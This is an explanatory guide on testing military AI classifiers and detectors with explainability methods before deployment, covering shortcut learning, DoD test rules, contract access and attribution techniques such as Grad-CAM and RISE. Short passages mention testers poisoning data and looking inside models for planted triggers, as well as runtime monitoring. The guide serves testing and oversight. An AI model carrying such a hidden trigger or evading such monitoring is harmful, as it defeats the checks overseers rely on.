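# Using explainability methods to find failure points in military AI before deployment

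## Why a good test score can hide a failure point

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone and satellite images, filter intelligence and rank possible targets. Before a force fields such a system, testers measure how often it gives the right answer. The score matters, but it does not show why the answers were right. A system that was right for a poor reason may start to fail when the weather or the sensor changes. An explanation method is any technique that shows what a model's output depends on. (Official documents also use the terms explainability, interpretability or visibility.) Testers use these methods to find likely failures early enough to repair the system or restrict its use.

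### Written software and trained models

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. For example, a program that flags overweight trucks at a checkpoint compares a scale reading with a limit, and anyone who can read the code can find that limit and correct it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, treats even older, rule-based AI as "just software" for testing purposes.

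In machine learning, developers instead start with examples, say 50,000 aerial photographs, each labelled to record whether it shows a missile launcher. They also need a model, which is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program feeds in a photograph, compares the model's output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Nobody writes a rule about launchers. Whatever rule the finished model follows is contained in its parameters, and an image model can have hundreds of millions of them. As the Department of Defense points out, the parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem, so a tester learns very little by reading them.

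A model with that many parameters could do well on its training examples just by fitting their quirks. Developers therefore split their data into a training set, which they use to set the parameters, and a test set, typically 10 to 30 percent of the whole, which they keep out of training to measure how the model performs on new examples. Official testers may hold back a further set that the developer never sees. Developers usually split the data at random, which keeps the comparison fair but also makes the test data resemble the training data, even in ways nobody thought about. For example, if all the photographs come from one firing range in July, the test photographs do too.

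Testers cannot try a system on every possible input. A grey image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these are static, but the number of meaningful combinations also grows quickly. Ten kinds each of terrain, weather, viewing angle, time of day and vehicle make 100,000 combinations, even without camouflage. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that testers cannot try every combination, so there will always be cases in which a system behaves in ways nobody anticipated.

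Aircraft engineers, like AI testers, cannot test every combination of conditions. They test at selected points and assume that behaviour changes smoothly in between, and they know from physics where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. But with many learned models, a small change in the input can flip the output, and the Department of Defense warns that in most cases no theory predicts where this will happen. Failures can occur in the middle of a model's normal operating conditions as well as at the edges.

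### What an average conceals

A failure point is a condition or kind of input for which a system's error rate is much higher than its overall score suggests. A good overall score can easily hide one.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 20 of which show smoke. The model gets 8 of those 20 wrong, which lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. If it also gets 10 of the 980 clear images wrong, it scores 98.2%, which would satisfy most programme managers. Yet its error rate is 40% in smoke, compared with about 1% in clear air.

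The overall figure is a weighted average, and whoever assembled the test set chose the weights. Here, images with smoke have a weight of 2%. If the same model were used in a battle where half the images contain smoke, its expected error rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 20%.

A tester can do this calculation only if somebody recorded which images contain smoke. Twenty images are also too few to measure the error rate precisely. With 8 errors in 20, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, which is still enough to show that smoke is a problem.

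The same pattern appears in published figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting and intelligence platform. According to a 2026 Air Force Times article, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, but its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article took these Pentagon figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they describe an older version of Maven than the one now in use.

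A test without a single failure can mislead too. A system with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^300 chance of getting through 300 trials without failing. That chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so a system that fails one time in a hundred would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean trials. Medical researchers use the same approximation for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it along with the warning that seeing no harm does not prove there is none. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

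Even that 1% holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Three hundred runs on clear days put no limit on the failure rate in smoke. If 2% of the runs, or six, included smoke, a model that errs 40% of the time in smoke would have nearly a 5% chance (0.6^6) of getting through all six. Simulators raise the same difficulty. Wallin recalls an autonomous dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When its developers put it into a real aircraft, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited them made the safety pilots switch it off.

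### Right answers from the wrong feature

Some failure points come from gaps in the data. For example, a model trained on no images from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold (US National Academies, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Others come from shortcuts, which are harder to notice. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data but has no lasting link to it, such as the ground behind a vehicle.

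*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this kind of hidden failure with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the objects' position instead of their shape.

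At least three rules solve the original task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give the same answer on any picture from the same source, so testing on more of those pictures can't show which rule the model uses. A test with the sizes shuffled would expose the pixel-counting rule, but someone has to think of shuffling them.

Models also learn shortcuts outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. The same problem occurs with text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake news dataset, reports that in a standard task where a model must judge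 whether a second sentence follows from a first, models given only the second sentence still do far better than chance. We learn more about the dataset than about the model from a good score on such a task.

The example most people have heard is probably false. In the story, an army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work well until someone noticed that the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and which set was sunny. None leads back to a primary source. The most likely origin is a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-detecting network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no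 sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion.

The same essay disputes the moral of the tank story as well as its facts. Developers now vary the brightness of training images, and they usually start from models already trained on huge mixed collections, so a shortcut as crude as brightness is unlikely to survive. If shortcuts regularly ruined working systems, the essay argues, people would have plenty of real cases to cite and would not need the tank story. That seems right about brightness, but it is less reassuring for military work, where images of a given enemy weapon may be few and may all come from one kind of sensor.

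### The Air Force targeting experiment

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) reports a real but thinly documented military case. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program. It performed well at first, when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images that one sensor had taken at an angle. When it then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which looked from almost directly above, Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent".

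The 90% was the program's own confidence, though people often retell the case as a fall from 90% accuracy to 25%. Many models attach a confidence figure to each answer that should indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Here it stayed high while the answers were mostly wrong. Defense One gives no measured accuracy for the first sensor and no count of images for the second, and the 25% is a general's spoken estimate. The case does suggest that an operator who watched the confidence figure would have had no warning. The National Academies explain that models in general cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside what they trained on.

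Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is hard to say which part of the data was responsible. Other research suggests that the angle is a plausible cause. *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019) tested building detectors on satellite images from 27 viewing positions and found that they performed poorly at angles absent from their training. A straight-down view isn't necessarily harder than a slanted one. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), a benchmark of drone images, found that detectors did better on straight-down views. If that carries over to missiles, the program struggled more because the view had changed than because of the view itself.

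But an obvious cause of failure can also draw attention away from a bigger one. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) ran five detectors trained mainly on ground-level photographs on 3,592 aerial images. The best reached 27.6% on F1, a score that combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. Much of one detector's trouble came from having to choose among 80 category names, not only from the overhead view, which hides features such as a car's wheels. When Tsourveloudis cut the list to the categories present in each image, that detector's F1 rose from 0.5% to as much as 7.4%, which is about fifteen times higher but still very low.

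### What an explanation could add

If the Air Force had known what its program's correct answers depended on, testers could have tried the riskiest conditions first. The view from above was an obvious risk if the program relied on the missile's side profile. If it relied on the ground around the launcher, a new country might have been a bigger risk than a new angle. An explanation can provide evidence of whether a model was right for a reason that will hold elsewhere. The Department of Defense similarly wants assurance that a model decides "for the right reasons" and did not just get lucky on a handful of test cases.

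Some models are readable by design and need no separate explanation. For example, a short decision tree might flag any vehicle longer than nine metres with a hot engine, and a tester can read the whole rule and object to it. Models that recognise objects in images are rarely this readable, so the tester usually has to apply a second technique to the finished model to get an explanation, which can be wrong even when the model's answer is right.

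How much an explanation covers also matters. One method in the Pentagon's guidebook is to retrain a model without one of its inputs, such as engine heat, and measure how much the output changes. Testers can measure this change for one truck or average it over the whole test set. The result for one truck may not hold for the next. In the average, a feature that drives the output only in smoke will look unimportant if only 2% of the images have smoke in them.

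There is some direct evidence that explanations can expose shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested an explanation-based method using five irrelevant sounds, each planted in recordings so that it accompanied the right answer. Models learned four of the sounds as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three, described the fourth (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms on models that had learned no shortcut. This is a good result, but the trial was small, and the researchers could check the findings against the sounds they had planted. Testers of a targeting model don't know in advance which shortcuts it may have learned. When an explanation points to the ground behind a vehicle, they still have to change the ground and see whether the model's answer changes.

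## How military AI is tested before fielding, and where explanations fit

Suppose the US Army is buying a small reconnaissance drone. Its camera photographs the ground, and an image classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) labels each vehicle as a missile launcher, a truck or something else. An analyst sees the labeled picture and decides what to report.

The drone would go through developmental testing and operational testing. Developmental testers work alongside the engineers to find faults and check technical requirements. Operational testers try out the whole system with typical users in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for use. Test agencies have to follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main text on operational testing of AI, while the department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is only advice. Explanation methods can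 help with both kinds of testing, but they are most useful early, when the developer can still collect more pictures or retrain the model cheaply.

### Five stages for one drone

Testing starts with the data. The developer, usually a company, collects and labels the pictures, and the program manager, the official in charge of the purchase, has to get the government's testers access to them. The testers check where the pictures came from, which conditions they cover and how reliable the labels are. This work produces a data management plan and a data card, a short document on the dataset's sources, labelling and intended use. For the drone, the data card might show that every snowy picture came from a single exercise.

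Many military systems have to work well on very rare events, and the Department of Defense warns that a representative dataset may be inadequate or even counterproductive in these cases. For example, if one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher, a random test sample of 5,000 vehicles has a 61% chance of containing no launchers.

Next, the developer and the government's developmental testers examine the model by itself, on an ordinary computer. They measure its accuracy, its precision (the share of reported launchers that are launchers) and its recall (the share of real launchers it finds). They record the model's abilities, limits and known problems in a model card. Explanation methods are easiest to use at this stage, because testers can run the model thousands of times without flying anything. Training involves chance, though, so retraining on the same pictures can produce a different model,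 and an explanation of the first may not hold for the second.

Engineers then install the model on the drone, and contractor and government testers check how it works with the camera, the processor and the radio link. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small processor, and the Department of Defense wants testers to consider how compression affects the model's behaviour. If testers used explainability methods on the original model in the laboratory, they should repeat at least some of those analyses on the compressed version. This stage produces evidence about the drone as a whole, including what happens when the model is wrong.

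Testers must then evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. For example, they could show analysts new pictures and ask, before the label appears, whether the classifier will get each one right. If the analysts expect it to do well in smoke and it does badly, they will trust it where it fails. These tests measure how well the analyst and the classifier work as a team. The Department of Defense also says that people who monitor an AI system must stay effective when they are overworked, tired or bored, so a short test with well-rested volunteers isn't enough.

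Last, the Army's operational test agency flies the complete system in realistic missions and reports whether it is effective and suitable. Live fire testers, who study how well a system survives attack, also try to deceive the classifier and poison its data.

A Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the department's independent authority on whether new weapons work before they reach the field. It reviews and approves the test plans of programs on its oversight list. In February 2026, that list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route called the middle tier, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A drone program outside the list would still have to follow the manual, but the office would not check its test plans.

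In practice the stages overlap and repeat. Each time the developer retrains the classifier on new pictures, its performance changes. Testers generally can't predict how much, so they have to redo some of the earlier tests and explanations.

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's manual requires a program to have four sets of data: a training set, a validation set, a test set and an independent test set. Nobody may use the training set to evaluate operational performance. Developers use the validation set, which comes from the same source as the training set, to choose settings such as how fast the model learns. They share the test set with the official testers so that both get comparable results. The test agency keeps the independent test set for its own use and never shows it to the developer.

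The independent test set must not share any items with the other three. It should reflect realistic military scenarios and include familiar, unfamiliar and some faulty inputs. For the drone, these could be clear summer pictures like those in the training set, pictures from a country it has never flown over, and a few taken through a dirty lens.

Ensuring that the training and independent sets have no items in common is a weak safeguard when the data comes from video. Two frames taken a second apart are different items, but they show the same truck on the same road. If one is in the training set and the other in the independent set, the model can score well by recognising the road. The manual partly guards against this by requiring test plans to describe how the datasets differ in origin and in the conditions they cover. For the drone, a careful tester would want independent pictures from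 flights not used for training, and preferably from different places.

Explanations can also use up the independent set. If a tester finds an error in one of its pictures and sends the developer that picture, with a heat map of the parts that influenced the answer, the developer may train on others like it. It makes sense to do most of the explaining on the shared test set and to replace any independent pictures that testers share with developers. The department already expects the independent set to grow over time.

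The manual lists interpretability as one factor in judging whether a system is effective and suitable. The Department of Defense defines it as how well humans can interpret the model's decisions, and lists it next to safety and security. The manual sets no minimum level and names no explanation method. A test agency could probably comply by asking analysts whether the labels made sense to them, but their answers would be poor evidence of whether the classifier relies on the ground behind the vehicle.

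The manual requires testers to evaluate the model as part of the whole system and to evaluate how well users can predict it. They must also test the model itself, but the checks the manual lists for this are optional. Testers can therefore choose which checks to run at the stage where explanation methods are most practical. Developmental testers also examine the model by itself, but their guidebook isn't binding. Neither document requires anyone to run an explanation method on the drone's classifier.

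The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers the drone. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department plans to extend the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI are mature. Until then, the manual would not cover a chatbot that the Army added to summarise the drone's findings.

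### Whether the rules have changed

The manual itself seems to be unchanged. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's newer name, Department of War, has entries up to July 2026 and still gives the manual's original date of 9 December 2024, with no amendments.

Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is less settled. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and test plans must satisfy it wherever it applies. It might not apply to a drone that only labels pictures for an analyst, but it would matter if the same classifier picked targets for a missile. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest version to January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)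 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order with concerns that a rapid revision could compress testing. No new version had been publicly reported by early December 2026, but one may exist, so anyone planning a test should check.

The White House also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials will review the methods before publishing them, and some methods may stay classified.

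Some names in the older texts are out of date. The manual makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office responsible for guidance on AI testing. That office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The guidebook refers to JCIDS, a process for setting military requirements that the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

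### What the guidebook advises on visibility

Section 3.5 of the guidebook is the fullest official US advice on using explanations in testing. The Department of Defense uses "visibility" to mean access to information about how a model reaches its outputs. People outside the development team should have enough visibility to judge when the model is trustworthy. Early in development, testers should use it to find cases in which the model is likely to fail, so that the developer can improve the model. Later, they should use it to judge whether good results will carry over to new conditions. Their findings become evidence in an assurance package, a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use.

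The guidebook describes several ways to measure how much each input matters. Testers can retrain the model without one input (drop column), scramble one input's values (permutation), or average the effect of adding an input to every combination of the others (Shapley values). A saliency map marks the inputs to which the output is most sensitive. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single example.

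Two more techniques come from ordinary engineering. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, or no effect at all. For example, rotating an overhead photograph by 90 degrees should not change the system's answer from "launcher" to "truck". Testers don't need to know what the vehicle is, because they only compare the two answers. In runtime monitoring, the system records its inputs, outputs and sometimes its internal activity during use, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. The Department of Defense suggests keeping the monitoring tools in place after fielding, because models change with each retraining. The extra weight and power use could be a serious drawback on a small drone.

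The department makes the fairly modest claim that knowing the most influential inputs gives insight "in some cases" and offers clues to how well a model will generalise. That seems right, but the guidebook leaves out some things that a team with an image classifier needs to know. Drop column suits data in tables, where each column has a meaning. Testers learn almost nothing from removing one pixel from a 10,000-pixel picture, so they have to work with larger patches. The section also has no procedure for checking an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computes, so a team could follow all of the section's advice and still act on a misleading heat map.

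Even a faithful explanation covers only the model. The Department of Defense discusses two self-driving car failures, in which one car dragged a pedestrian and another hit an articulated bus. The analysis it cites found weaknesses in oversight, design, maintenance and testing, including maps with the wrong number of lanes. Explaining what the cars' vision models had learned would have helped with only some of these weaknesses.

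### Rules outside the United States

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under one of these, called understanding, the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways of providing that understanding. According to the 2022 policy, some machine learning models are difficult to explain fully. For those models, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies the people accountable for the system. A British team might therefore meet the principle by testing the outputs thoroughly without explaining the model, much as an American team could.

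In October 2024, India launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework for its armed forces. Of its five principles, transparency bears most directly on explanations; the others are reliability and robustness, safety and security, fairness, and privacy. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025, but it is only advisory. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a binding duty to explain a military model in Europe would have to come from a national government.

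### Listing the suspected failures

A test team should decide which failures it suspects before it chooses an explanation method. It can identify them from the mission and the data. The Department of Defense accepts that broad testing in realistic conditions may be unaffordable, and recommends concentrating on the parts of a design that matter most and that operations are most likely to stress.

The team bases its list of test conditions on the mission. Suppose the Army wants to fly the drone over forests in winter, at twice the altitude of the training flights, against an enemy who uses nets and decoys. The list should then include snow, trees, nets, decoys and vehicles that look small from that altitude. The team should mark the conditions under which a failure would be disastrous, even if they are rare, because improving a model's average performance can make its worst-case performance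 worse.

The data supplies the coincidences that a model could learn as shortcuts. Suppose the training set has 50,000 pictures, of which 4,000 show launchers. The team counts how many of each kind show desert:

| | Launcher | No launcher | Share with a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 3,700 | 9,200 | 28.7% |
| Other ground | 300 | 36,800 | 0.8% |

A desert picture is about 35 times as likely to contain a launcher as any other picture. The classifier could therefore gain a lot by using the ground, though the count doesn't prove that it does. The team can make this count without access to the model. It needs only the labels and the metadata, which records each picture's location, time and sensor.

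Developers may generate synthetic pictures when real pictures of an enemy weapon are scarce, but the Department of Defense expects the synthetic ones to be especially hard to validate. A synthetic launcher may look right to a person and still have unusually sharp edges. If all the launchers in the training and test pictures are synthetic and all the trucks are real, the classifier could get nearly every test picture right by detecting sharp edges.

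Before looking at the heat maps, the team should write down, for each suspicion, which feature the model might be using, which pictures would test this, and what result would count as a fault. Otherwise it will be tempted to find whatever it expected in the maps. For example, the team might count reliance on the ground as a fault if recall drops by more than ten percentage points when the same launchers appear in front of forest.

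### Getting access in the contract

Many explanation methods need access to material that belongs to the company that developed the model. A Department of Defense manual requires program managers to make the developer's datasets, trained models and metadata available to the test team, with the necessary data rights. Test agencies also help shape contract terms on access to the model's design, parameters (weights), training and validation data, and training settings. Because the manual binds officials rather than companies, a company has to provide only what its contract requires. The department notes in its guidebook that diagnostic information will be available only if the contract provides for it.

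Companies may regard all of this as valuable intellectual property, including the synthetic data. The guidebook suggests inviting bids with different levels of sharing, so that testers can estimate how much time and money each level would save. If a company charges $2 million more to include the parameters, but having them would save $3 million on test flights, the more expensive bid is the better one.

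*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO interviewed officials at five federal agencies and studied 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them military. Officials at all five agencies had trouble with data ownership and intellectual property, with defining requirements and contract terms, and with choosing test methods. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each problem is.

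The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capability as fast as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training afterwards. They gave small contracts to several vendors and tested the products before making larger commitments. Other programs could start the same way, and could ask for access to the models while the vendors are still competing.

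Contracts can also prevent testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) met a deadline by buying a planning tool through an existing contract, and then could not require the vendor to test improvements after the award. In another case, GAO found that FEMA officials knew their model for assessing disaster damage in aerial pictures did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and expected more errors in regions missing from its training data. They told the vendor, but left no record for other officials who might use the same contract. GAO checked the policies of four agencies, including the Department of Defense, and found that none required officials to collect such lessons systematically. All four agreed to change this.

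The White House budget office has told federal agencies to keep their evaluation data away from the vendor and to make it as similar as possible to the data the system will receive in use. This is close to the manual's rule on the independent test set. But a standards official told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet. A contract therefore can't simply refer to a standard test, and the team has to specify the tests itself.

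Contracts should also cover updates, because an explanation of one version of a model may be wrong about the next. Agencies often buy AI as a continuing service, and commercial developers keep changing their models. The White House wants contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. For the drone, the contract could require the company to announce each new version and hand over its parameters before installing it.

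If the company built the drone's classifier on top of another firm's model, it may never have had the original training pictures and so may be unable to supply them. The test team should find this out before signing the contract, because some explainability methods can't be used without those pictures.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the suspected failure and on what the contract allows. Besides the methods in the guidebook, testers can use a masking test, which removes part of every picture, such as the vehicle, and measures how well the model still performs. They can sort the model's mistakes into error groups, sets of similar inputs that it handles unusually badly. With enough access, they can also look inside the model to find what it has learned, including any planted trigger, a pattern that someone has trained it to react to wrongly.

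| Method | Access it needs | Failure it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels against metadata | Training labels and records of place, time and sensor | A coincidence that the model could have learned | A few hours, if the records exist |
| Saliency map | Parameters | Reliance on the wrong part of a picture | Little computing, but people have to read the maps |
| LIME | Running the model and seeing its scores | Reliance on the wrong part of a picture | Often hundreds of runs or more per picture |
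| Permutation | Running the model on labelled test data | Heavy reliance on one input, such as altitude | One pass through the test set per input |
| Drop column | Training data and training program | Heavy reliance on one input | One retraining per input |
| Shapley values | Training data and program for the exact version | Inputs that matter mainly in combination | Enormous unless testers approximate |
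| Masking test | Running the model, sometimes retraining it | Good scores that don't depend on the vehicle | One pass through the test set, or one retraining |
| Metamorphic testing | Running the model | Answers that change when they should not | Making realistic altered pictures |
| Error grouping | Test pictures, labels and model outputs | A condition that nobody thought of recording | Many labelled pictures, and people to check the groups |
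| Looking inside the model | Parameters and internal signals | Unwanted concepts or a planted trigger | Specialist staff and computing |
| Runtime monitoring | Instruments on the drone | Unfamiliar inputs and declining performance in use | Weight, power and cooling |

The methods differ greatly in how much computing time they need. If a model has 12 inputs, such as colour bands, heat and altitude, and takes two days to train, drop column needs 12 retrainings, or 24 days. Exact Shapley values need a model for every combination of inputs. That is 2^12, or 4,096, models, which would take more than 22 years to train on the same computer. Testers therefore use approximations that don't retrain the model. The guidebook describes a version of permutation that refits the model, but the more common version only shuffles the values in the test data and is much faster.

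The outputs available to testers can matter too. The Department of Defense notes that LIME works best on models with a continuous numerical output. A classifier usually computes a score for each category, but the finished product may display only the winning label. If the contract gives testers only the labels, LIME will miss any shift in the scores that is too small to change the label.

To check the suspicion about desert ground, a team with the model's parameters could start with saliency maps for a few hundred launcher pictures. If the maps often highlight the ground, the team could then run metamorphic tests that show the same launchers on different ground. A team without the parameters could use LIME instead of saliency maps, as long as the company lets it see the model's scores.

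## Finding which parts of an input drive a decision

An attribution is an explanation that scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For a picture, testers usually draw the scores as a heat map, with the most influential areas in red. If the drone's classifier labels a picture "launcher" and the hottest area is the sand beside the vehicle, that gives some support to the suspicion about desert ground. But each method defines influence differently, so two methods can give different maps for the same picture and model, and testers need to know which definition they are using.

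### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂y/∂x, where y is the classifier's score for the launcher category and x is a pixel's brightness. It measures how fast the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If the score rises by 0.02 per unit of brightness, the gradient is 0.02. Software can compute the gradients for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the model, but it needs the model's parameters.

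A gradient map highlights pixels where a tiny change would move the score quickly. But the score can also depend heavily on a feature whose gradient is zero. Suppose a model gives one point for wheels and one for a missile tube, and caps the total at one. When both are clearly visible, fading either slightly leaves the score at one, so both gradients are zero, even though hiding both features would reduce the score to zero.

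Gradient maps also separate categories poorly. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical for a photograph containing both animals. A tester would have the same trouble with a picture of a launcher parked next to a truck.

Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on larger areas. It applies to convolutional networks, a common type of image model that scans a picture for small patterns and combines them into larger ones. Each layer of the network produces feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and combines them in two steps:

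weight of feature map k = average of ∂y/∂A over all cells A in map k

heat in a cell = sum over k of (weight of map k × value of map k in that cell), with negative totals set to zero

For example, suppose one feature map responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.6, and another responds to bushes and has a weight of −0.1. A cell where the wheel map reads 3 and the bush map reads 2 gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. A cell where the wheel map reads 0 and the bush map reads 4 gets −0.4, which becomes zero.

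A hot cell therefore contains patterns that raise the launcher score. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A map this coarse may separate a truck from the road but not a wheel from its shadow. Setting negative totals to zero also hides whatever counts against the label. Testers who want to know why the classifier missed a launcher under a net can reverse the sign of the gradients to map the areas that lower the score.

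Grad-CAM needs access to a model's parameters and feature maps, but it is very fast because it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass per picture. It can also help developers fix a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the search but got only 82% right on a more balanced test. The heat maps were hottest on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the men and women in the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the total number of pictures the same, and retrained the model, which then got 90% right. The researchers used the heat maps to decide what to count, but most of the evidence came from the count and the retraining.

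### Hiding parts of the picture at random

A team without the parameters can hide parts of a picture and see what happens to the score. Suppose it divides a launcher picture into the target (the vehicle), its shadow and the clutter (the ground and bushes around it). It runs the classifier with every combination of regions visible and the rest greyed out, and gets these invented scores:

| Regions visible | Launcher score |
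|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Target and shadow | 6 |
| Target and clutter | 8 |
| Shadow and clutter | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

Real pictures have too many possible regions for a complete table, so Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed sampling. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) lays a coarse grid over the picture, say 7 by 7, and hides each cell with a probability of one half. It enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, blurs the edges and shifts it by a random amount. This makes one mask. The software repeats this for thousands of masks, runs the model on each masked picture, and computes for every pixel:

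importance = [sum over all masks of (score of masked picture × visibility of the pixel)] ÷ (number of masks × average visibility)

A pixel's visibility is 1 where the mask leaves it unchanged, 0 where the mask hides it completely, and in between near the mask's blurred edges. The researchers use a coarse grid because hiding single pixels creates speckle that can distort the model's output, and because masking pixel by pixel would allow far too many possible masks to sample well.

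RISE needs only the picture and the model's scores. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of removal methods, points out that, apart from the blurred edges, a pixel's importance is the average score when that pixel is visible. In the table, the average with the target visible is (4 + 6 + 8 + 10) ÷ 4 = 7. The clutter gets 6.25 and the shadow 5.25. The order is sensible, but the shadow looks three-quarters as important as the target, mainly because the target is often visible at the same time. Subtracting the average score when each region is hidden gives a better comparison: 5 for the target, 3.5 for the clutter and 1.5 for the shadow.

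The maps are also noisy because they depend on which masks were randomly drawn. Halving the noise takes about four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps still had hot spots in the background.

### Explaining object detectors

Many military systems use an object detector, which names each object and draws a box around it. A classifier gives one score per category to track, but a detector may propose hundreds of boxes, and these change when parts of the image are hidden. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors but do not explain why the detector places a box where it does.

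Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended RISE to cover the box. Their method, D-RISE, starts from the detection that the tester wants to explain. For each masked picture, it compares every proposed box with that detection:

similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the category scores × confidence that the box holds any object

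The similarity is the box overlap multiplied by the match between category scores and by the confidence. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.36. A box in the wrong place therefore scores close to zero even if its label is right. The highest similarity in each masked picture then replaces the classifier's score in RISE. A hot area is one that helps the detector put this label on this box.

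D-RISE can also help explain why a detector missed an object, because the tester can draw the box by hand. In one image, a detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model has probably picked up the relevant features and lost the object at a later step, such as the one that discards overlapping boxes. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the model may never have learned the features. For a missed launcher, a map that highlighted relevant features would point to a problem with the detector's settings, while a map that highlighted none would point to the training data.

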